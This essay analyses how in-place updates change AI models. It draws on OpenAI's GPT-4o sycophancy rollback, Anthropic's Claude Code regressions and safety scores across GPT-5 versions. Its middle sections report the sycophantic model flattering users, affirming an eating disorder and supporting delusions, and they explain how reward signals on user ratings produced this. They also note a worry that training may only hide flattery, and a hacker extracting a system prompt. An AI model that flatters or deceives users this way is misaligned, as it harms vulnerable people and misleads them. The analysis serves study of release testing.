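The guarantee depends on the current model already meeting the requirement and on the test data representing the cases the model will encounter in use. Because the test data is a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It doesn't ensure that the model will learn anything new, since a range containing only the current weights would be safe but would rule out every update. If the developer adds a requirement with each update, the weights must stay within the overlap of all the safe ranges, which each new requirement can shrink but not enlarge.

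Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages, all tasks whose answers a computer can score. A developer would find it much harder to write a measurable requirement that a chatbot never encourage a vulnerable person to harm themselves.

Usama and Qadir certify a model's answers instead of its weights. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the questions it intends to affect, so that it can't change the description later. It then runs the old and new versions on real requests and counts how many answers change on questions outside that description, which doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

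With ordinary training, too many answers changed. Far fewer changed when Usama and Qadir also trained the new model to repeat the old model's choices on a range of everyday questions. They could then certify, using a few hundred to a few thousand requests, that no more than 5% of answers outside the boundary had changed. On one of the two main models, the extra training reversed part of a small improvement in medicine.

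Even a 5% limit is loose for a developer that updates every month. Twelve updates that each changed 5% of answers could change as many as 60% over a year. To keep the total below 5%, the developer would have to limit each update to about 0.4%. And for open-ended chat, most people's main use of ChatGPT, Usama and Qadir could not certify any of the updates they tested.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by leaving the weights alone. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend keeping fast-changing information in documents or a separate memory that the model consults, and retraining the model less often, with regression tests each time. They report no experiments, but the evidence on flips supports the idea. If a shop that uses a chatbot changes its returns policy, its staff can replace one document, see what changed and restore the old text if the new one causes trouble.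 They should still test the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot may misread the new document.

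## What did the April 2025 GPT-4o update show?

In April 2025 OpenAI made what it considered a fairly subtle change to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with people even when doing so was untruthful or bad for them. OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and three days later a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) had found the first report thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The two reports show outsiders in unusual detail how a developer tests and approves an in-place update.

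### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to curb the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday.

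The prompt change was quick but limited in effect. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. In his copies, the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

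Some of the flattery was merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business idea. Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

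About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the new version was available to all of them for roughly three days before OpenAI began rolling it back. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it gave seriously harmful advice, but even a rate of one in 100,000 weekly users would mean that 5,000 people received it.

### How several improvements added up to a fault

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, its engineers often test many small training adjustments separately and then combine them in a single model. During post-training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and how likely they are to please the user. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high combined score, so the weight of each signal strongly affects how the model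 learns to answer.

OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

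OpenAI didn't publish the signals' weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Each new signal scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and takes 15% of the total weight from the main signal.

| New signals added | Score of honest answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
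| 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When any one of the new signals is added, the honest answer still scores well above the flattering one, but when all three are added, the flattering answer scores higher. An engineer who tested the signals separately would see that training still favored honesty each time.

This simplifies the real process, because memory and fresher data aren't reward signals, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. In its first report, OpenAI blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, likewise reports that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to the weight given to conversations that users had liked. The thumbs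 data was probably the largest cause, but OpenAI's longer report is more useful for judging small updates because it shows why testing each change individually wasn't enough.

### What the release gates showed

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check before release.

In the offline tests, OpenAI gave the model fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also measured its chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

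OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. They weren't designed to find the harm a sycophantic model can do to a well-meaning person just by agreeing with them. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

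OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the product. The new version, known internally as HH, did well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred it to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to test the result. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing. This is the over-training problem that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. A longer A/B test would not necessarily have helped, for the same reason. A staged rollout limits exposure only if the developer recognises the fault when the first users encounter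 it, and here the first users' ratings made the fault look like an improvement.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. These experienced model designers spent time talking to each new version, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the April version felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on two sets of favorable test results over these subjective impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

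The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than its report suggests. OpenAI had also come to treat the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure, which probably made it harder to hold back a version that raised that share.

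OpenAI had less excuse for not having a sycophancy test. Its Model Spec, the public guidelines for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't made their work part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI definitely should have had such tests, though he also asked what they would have shown.

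### A quick reversal, to a flawed version

Supporters of frequent updates can point to how quickly the fault ended. Users noticed it almost at once, OpenAI acknowledged it within two days of the full release, and the old version was still available. The episode lasted less than a week, and because the update was small, users lost little when OpenAI withdrew it.

Critics can point to how easily the fault reached everyone. OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce proactively, and it explained too little about the changes in its release notes. A person who got bad advice that weekend might not have known that the model had changed since Wednesday. The public discovered the problem only by using the model, which was Chaudhry's complaint about gradual rollouts.

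The rollback was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. Altman also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. OpenAI chose GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Warning signs had been appearing since March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing secrets of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued OpenAI. The April version was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain a problem that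 continued through the spring and summer.

This weakens the idea that the public will catch what the developer misses. HH was a sudden change, and users objected within a weekend. GG was less extreme and drew no comparable outcry during the roughly four weeks it was the default before HH replaced it. If OpenAI had reached HH's level of flattery through ten smaller updates, people might have got used to each one, as with bio-creep in medical trials. Even a comparison with GPT-4o's original version would have revealed the drift only if it included a test for sycophancy.

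### Would a larger, rarer release have been caught?

If OpenAI had saved these changes for an annual release, it would probably have run more tests, brought in red teams and published a system card. Outside researchers and journalists would also have examined a new model more closely than an unannounced update with the same name. The testers would have had more time to work out why the model felt wrong.

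But more time wouldn't have produced a sycophancy test unless somebody had decided to build one, and red teams mostly look for harms they already know about. The testers noticed the problem in the time they had but lacked the authority to stop the release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that they should have a veto unless someone can persuade them that the release is sound. The veto would work equally well for annual and monthly releases, but a company would feel more pressure to override it when a year of work depended on the result.

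OpenAI's next major release is a partial test of this. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default in August 2025 with a long system card, which this time included a section on sycophancy. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency and mental distress, and it didn't finish those tests until October. When it ran them on the 15 August version of GPT-5, only 51% of the answers on emotional reliance and 27% of those on delusions, psychosis and mania were acceptable, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so most real conversations would have gone much better. Still, OpenAI had put out a major release without a test for a risk it had named three months before.

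The repair came in an in-place update of GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which raised the two scores to 98% and 93%. Under an annual schedule, users would have waited until the following summer. (The update had a small cost elsewhere. On a test of factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%.)

Google's models give another reason to doubt that large releases are safer when it comes to sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores, where higher means more sycophantic, of 1.43 for the second generation of Gemini, 1.83 for version 2.5 and 1.48 for the third generation. The increase in version 2.5 was small but too consistent to be chance, and the third generation only returned to roughly the second's level.

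The April update is, if anything, evidence for smaller bundles. Had OpenAI released the changes one at a time, it would have seen which one tipped the model into flattery and could have withdrawn only that one. That change wouldn't fully explain the flattery, though, since in the made-up example the third signal does no more damage than the first two.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. In training GPT-5, it scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests, the new default model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

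These figures come from OpenAI's own measurements, and training a model against a score can make the score less trustworthy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that a model trained this way may learn flattery too subtle for people to notice, though it still describes that as a large improvement for now. Adler had similarly told Goldman in April that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may only teach it not to be obvious about it.

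OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It has kept the first promise fairly well. Soon after GPT-5's launch, it told users that it was making the model warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes this notice and includes a complaint that "Great question!" had started appearing in answers where it hadn't before. By 2026, OpenAI was listing in-place updates in its changelog. It has been less careful about explaining limitations, and the one-sentence entry for 16 March 2026 doesn't mention any.

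By late 2025, users could choose from personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", as OpenAI had promised in its first report. OpenAI had also planned to let volunteers try some updates early in an "alpha" phase, but the March 2026 notice doesn't mention one.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. This promise is also the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely hear about the versions OpenAI rejects and can't tell how often it has blocked one for these reasons. Commercial pressure also continued after the update. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked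 to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it never promised to stop using thumbs-up data. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* describes this omission as the main gap in the reforms. It also argues that testing for sycophancy won't catch the next fault that nobody has thought to test for. That problem is hard to solve with any list of tests, which is a reason to give expert testers real power to delay a release.

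### Sycophancy in later versions

Independent measurements also show that GPT-5 was an improvement. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another AI model to play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested both models through the API and through the ordinary chat interface, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand. In the chat interface, GPT-4o was about three times as prone as GPT-5 to harmful behaviour, such as praising the user or treating a delusion as true. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The sample was small and the simulated users were more extreme than most real ones, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the rates.

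Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October results for GPT-5's API version with those from mid-August, using the same prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the proportions had reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update may explain the difference, although they don't establish the cause. Either way, changing a model in place can apparently alter this kind of behaviour as much as a new generation can.

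Many users preferred the more flattering model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. The users in the April A/B test were therefore expressing a real preference, and a developer that relies on such preferences to approve updates should expect the problem to recur.

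By September 2026 sycophancy was a smaller problem but still present. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in 390 scenarios designed to elicit it. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them with an ordinary system prompt and 3.1% with one that prioritized accuracy. But the second prompt also raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% on 110 scenarios where reassurance was appropriate, and across all eight models about half of the new failures of this kind were severe. A developer that responds to complaints about flattery by quickly changing the prompt could easily make a model worse at reassuring users when it should.

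*FIGS* also helps explain why OpenAI's tests and ratings had missed so much in 2025. Of the sycophantic failures it identified, 94% came after the model's first reply. Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single answer, but the harm tends to build up over a conversation. OpenAI was still adjusting the balance when it updated GPT-6 in October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback.

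## Why did three small changes to Claude Code take weeks to untangle?

OpenAI combined several training changes in one GPT-4o update. A year later, Anthropic shipped three changes to its coding agent Claude Code separately, but still needed weeks to explain users' complaints. Claude Code consists of a Claude model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, files and tools.

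One of the three changes altered a default setting, another altered the harness, and the third added a length limit to the system prompt. None changed the model's weights. Engineers can read changes like these line by line, which they can't do with post-training, so these should have been among the easiest updates to diagnose.

### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic explained the changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published on 23 April 2026.

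| Change | In effect | Days | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Shorter waits |
| Harness deletes old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Faster, cheaper restarts |
| System prompt limits the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Less wordy answers |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the product. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium.

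The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recent conversations for a while, which reduces the processing needed for the next message. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the stored copy was no longer available, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning to reduce the amount of text that had to be processed again. The harness should have done this once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving Claude with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

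Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The instruction was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It also applied to two older models. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

### One vague decline

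By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, for 12 days, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls all three overlapping. The caching bug then continued alone for three days, followed by six days with none of the three faults. Someone who knew the schedule could have told the three changes apart fairly easily.

Users didn't know the schedule of the changes, which affected them differently. A programmer who had set the effort level by hand never got the lower default. One who finished every session without a long break never encountered the caching bug. A third might have noticed nothing until 16 April, and could then have blamed the brand-new model. When users complained in the same places, their complaints together looked like a broad decline that came and went.

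Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Many of its staff were also using a version for testing new features, not the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the bug's cause took more than a week.

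Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) reported having 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in fresh ones. A staged rollout would have caught the bug only if the first group included people who often return to idle sessions.

Diagnosis took up only part of the seven weeks. Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting from the first day, and the setting stayed in place for 34 days mostly because Anthropic and its users disagreed about whether the extra speed was worth the loss in quality. The caching bug was hard to diagnose. The length limit did harm for only four days before Anthropic removed it, which is the kind of quick reversal that supporters of small updates promise.

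### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Anthropic found the problem with the length limit through ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. It took lines out of the system prompt and ran a wider set of tests than it had used before release. In one of those tests, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the limit in place.

One bad result among many tests can be chance, but a drop of the same size in two models is less likely to be. Anthropic could also withdraw the limit easily, so it didn't need to be certain first.

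Testing every line this way takes a lot of computation. Suppose Claude solves 80% of test tasks without a certain line and 77% with it. A developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt would take roughly 150,000 runs, and each run of a coding agent can take many minutes. Using the same tasks for every version would reduce the number of runs, but it would still be large for a prompt that changes every few weeks.

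Removing lines one at a time can also miss faults that two lines cause together. Anthropic wrote that the limit had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, much as OpenAI's training changes had caused harm in combination. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the reversal. If so, Anthropic may have removed the most harmful line but left others that contributed to the problem.

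### What Laurenzo's logs recorded

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, had a better record of the decline than most users. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her calling Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Her main finding was that Claude used to research a problem before editing, but now started editing almost straight away.

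VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the number of files Claude read for each file it edited. The last column below adds Anthropic's dates.

| Period | Files read per edit | Anthropic's changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | None |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | Lower effort, for the last four days |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | Lower effort throughout |

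Most of the fall came too early for Anthropic's three causes to explain it. Four days of lower effort could hardly have pulled a 23-day average down to 2.8, unless Laurenzo's team did most of its editing on those days. The caching bug and the length limit came after the last period in the table. InfoQ wrote that the symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's causes, which is fair apart from the timing.

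Laurenzo suspected a different change. In early March, Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from users, and complaints rose as it did so. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. If he was right, she had blamed a change that only coincided with the problem, which is an easy mistake when a product changes every few days.

Cherny pointed to the lower effort setting and to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in early February that lets the model decide how long to reason. The effort setting can't be the whole answer. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote on X that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at maximum effort. Cherny then read five transcripts from another user and confirmed on the forum Hacker News that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning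 on the turns where it made things up. He suspected adaptive thinking, whose February release fits the timing of Laurenzo's figures better than any of the three changes. Anthropic didn't include it among the causes in its April explanation.

According to VibeCodeHQ, Cherny also confirmed that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline, although the caching bug had already shipped on 26 March. It seems unlikely that he was hiding it, given how long his colleagues took to find it, so even the head of the product couldn't tell from a list of recent changes which ones mattered.

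Laurenzo's figures come from one team, which was running far more agents at once by March than in February, so some of the shift in Claude's behaviour may reflect a change in the work. The team's requests to the model rose about eightyfold, while the number of prompts its staff typed barely changed. Laurenzo estimated that wasted effort by the agents had raised requests to 8 to 16 times what the expansion alone would explain, but no one can separate the effects of waste and expansion with much confidence from the logs alone.

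### When does a small step make a fault easier to find?

Checking the newest change first works only if changes arrive one at a time, far enough apart for faults to appear, and nothing else is changing. Claude Code never met the last condition that spring, because besides making the three faulty changes, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, hid the reasoning, ran internal experiments and launched a new model.

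A developer that can't wait between changes can instead separate their effects by giving them to different groups of users. Suppose it assigns two changes at random and independently, so that a quarter of users get neither, a quarter get only the first, a quarter get only the second, and a quarter get both. The failure rates here are invented.

| | Old caching | New caching |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 10% | 12% |
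| Medium effort | 13% | 19% |

Lower effort alone adds three percentage points to the failure rate, and the new caching alone adds two. Together they add nine, so four points come from the combination. If the developer had instead given everyone lower effort first and the new caching three weeks later, failures would have risen from 10% to 13% and then to 19%. The developer would have blamed the caching for six points, although the caching alone adds only two.

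Comparing groups at the same time also separates the effects of the two changes from anything that affects every group, such as a new model that makes results worse in the same week. This fails when another experiment reaches only some of the groups, as happened with Anthropic's staff. The developer also needs a reliable record of who had which version. The number of groups doubles with each change, so measuring every combination of three changes takes eight groups.

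The Claude Code case counts only against releasing small changes faster than the developer can tell their effects apart. It isn't a reason to save changes up, because if Anthropic had put all three into one large release, every fault would have started on the same day and been even harder to trace.

### Bad code and dangerous code

These faults affected quality more than safety. People complained about forgetfulness, shortcuts and wasted money, and there is no evidence in this case that Claude became more likely to help with an attack or harm a vulnerable user. The case shows how hard a fault can be to trace, but not how often small updates cause serious harm.

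The line between lower quality and a safety problem is less clear for a coding agent than for most products, because poor code can leave a system open to attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His measure combined defects, security problems and the share of tasks completed, so it doesn't show how much of the drop concerned security. He worried that inexperienced programmers wouldn't notice the flaws. A commenter quoted by InfoQ made a similar point about automated work, where a mistake may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

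The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1 and about 30% for OpenAI's models. That is a poor result for Opus 4.7, but it isn't evidence of a sudden decline. Veracode was also comparing models, while the faults in March and April were in the software around them.

A safety fault might well take longer to find. Programmers noticed these problems because their own work suffered, and Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. Someone who finds that a model has become easier to misuse has no reason to report it, and many users were pleased when GPT-4o flattered them.

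### Would the remedies have worked?

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it would add a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual rollout.

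The wider tests would probably have caught the length limit, since that is how Anthropic eventually found it. A gradual rollout of the lower effort setting would have let Anthropic compare complaints from users with and without it before making it the default for everyone.

It is more doubtful that these safeguards would have caught the caching bug. Anthropic saw that change as a way to save time and money, so its engineers might not have classed it as a threat to Claude's abilities. Using the public version might not have helped either, because the display experiment hid the bug there too. Better code review is more promising. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew where the bug was, and it didn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary changes.

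Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware. According to InfoQ (2025), one of them affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and Anthropic said the reports had not pointed to any single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which users blame the model for faults in the software around it.

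It is hard to know whether a similar problem has occurred since April 2026, because a mild decline in quality is visible only to someone who measures it. Outright failures are much easier to detect. On 16 June 2026, about one in ten requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began returning errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that the company announced an investigation six minutes after the errors began and fixed them within two hours.

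The subtler faults may be getting harder for people to trace. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that Anthropic said nobody on the team kept a complete picture of how the program worked. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

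## Do successive updates make a model safer or less safe?

Programmers noticed when Claude Code's work got worse, but few people would notice if a chatbot became slightly more willing to describe a method of self-harm. Detecting such a change requires asking successive versions the same dangerous questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the default models released in ChatGPT on 6 August, includes such a comparison of five successive versions.

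It matters that all five took the same tests, because OpenAI keeps changing its questions, rules and grading. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards.

### Five versions on the same tests

Each score is the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules on a subject, so a score of 0.9 means one answer in ten broke them. The first eight rows come from difficult prompts based on real use. For the last row, a simulated user held a long conversation about self-harm, and OpenAI checked every reply.

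| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant (3 Mar) | GPT-5.5 Instant (5 May) | May update (28 May) | June update (24 Jun) | GPT-5.6 Sol (6 Aug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
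| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

In the long conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules fell from 18% in March to 3% in June, then rose to 10% in August. On gore, GPT-5.5 Instant broke the rules in 40% of its answers, about twice as often as the previous version, and the May update reversed nearly all of that increase.

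The next table averages the eight single-prompt rows. The size of change ignores direction, so a gain in one category can't cancel out a loss in another.

| Step | Kind | Average size of change | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | New version | 0.045 | 0.864 (from 0.900) |
| May update | In-place | 0.079 | 0.942 |
| June update | In-place | 0.026 | 0.942 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New version | 0.026 | 0.922 |

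The May update produced the largest change, although OpenAI's changelog had described it as a style update that made answers more readable and used fewer bullet points. Seven of the eight scores rose, and the other was unchanged. Some of the gains only recovered what GPT-5.5 Instant had lost, but both scores for sexual content ended at least ten points above those of GPT-5.3 Instant. Gains this uniform look more like the result of deliberate safety training than a side effect of a change in style. If so, users could learn little from the changelog about what the update contained.

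Both new versions lowered the average score, while one in-place update raised it and the other left it level. Four steps are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that models become less safe mainly through small, quiet updates, or show the steady decline that bio-creep would produce.

The scores moved back and forth a lot. The changes over the four steps add up to an average of 0.176 per category, yet the August model differs from the March one by only 0.048. Someone who skipped the three versions in between would have experienced about a quarter of the change and avoided the 23 days when GPT-5.5 Instant was at its worst on gore. But that period lasted only 23 days because OpenAI was willing to change the model again.

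### How much of this is noise?

Some of the movement is chance. The table doesn't give the number of prompts in each test, but the extremism scores of 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906 match 50, 49 and 48 acceptable answers out of 53. If the test did have 53 prompts, the fall in August was a difference of two answers.

Another of OpenAI's results supports the same conclusion. On prompts about eating disorders from users under 18, the score rose from 0.635 in June to 0.808 in August, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. A change that large would fall short of significance at the usual 5% threshold only if the test had about 50 prompts or fewer.

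The larger changes are less likely to be due to chance. OpenAI found that the six-point fall on gore in August was significant, so the changes of about twenty points on the same test in May can hardly be chance. It also found significant declines in August on the tests of sexual content and long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version 21 times across its tests of disallowed content, images, under-18s and simulated conversations. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so it probably doesn't explain all three declines.

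The scores don't show how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in everyday use, because OpenAI again tested cases that its models had handled badly and ran the models without the product's filters. For example, ChatGPT has an extra safeguard meant to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, so the August decline on sexual content may have had little effect on what people saw.

Choosing questions that earlier models failed can also make later models look better than they are. If some of the cases came from failures of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.5, those models were bound to score badly on them. An equally flawed successor would probably score better because many of its failures would be on other questions, and the test would not yet have questions written for faults that first appear in the new version.

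The average also gives gore the same weight as sexual content involving minors, though few people would consider them equally harmful. The figures cover only five months of one developer's models, and that developer did the grading.

### A decline that OpenAI accepted

The most worrying result for August is in long conversations about self-harm, where the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If replies failed independently, the chance of at least one bad reply in a ten-reply conversation would rise from 29% to 65%. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figures would be lower, but a single bad reply may be enough to harm a person in crisis.

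Scores on OpenAI's other self-harm tests barely changed. The score for single prompts fell from 0.937 to 0.934, the score for images fell by 1.5 points, and the score for users under 18 rose by 1 point. A developer that had run only those three tests would have missed the fault, which, as with sycophancy, appeared mainly in longer conversations.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway. It had tried the model on real users before the launch and seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

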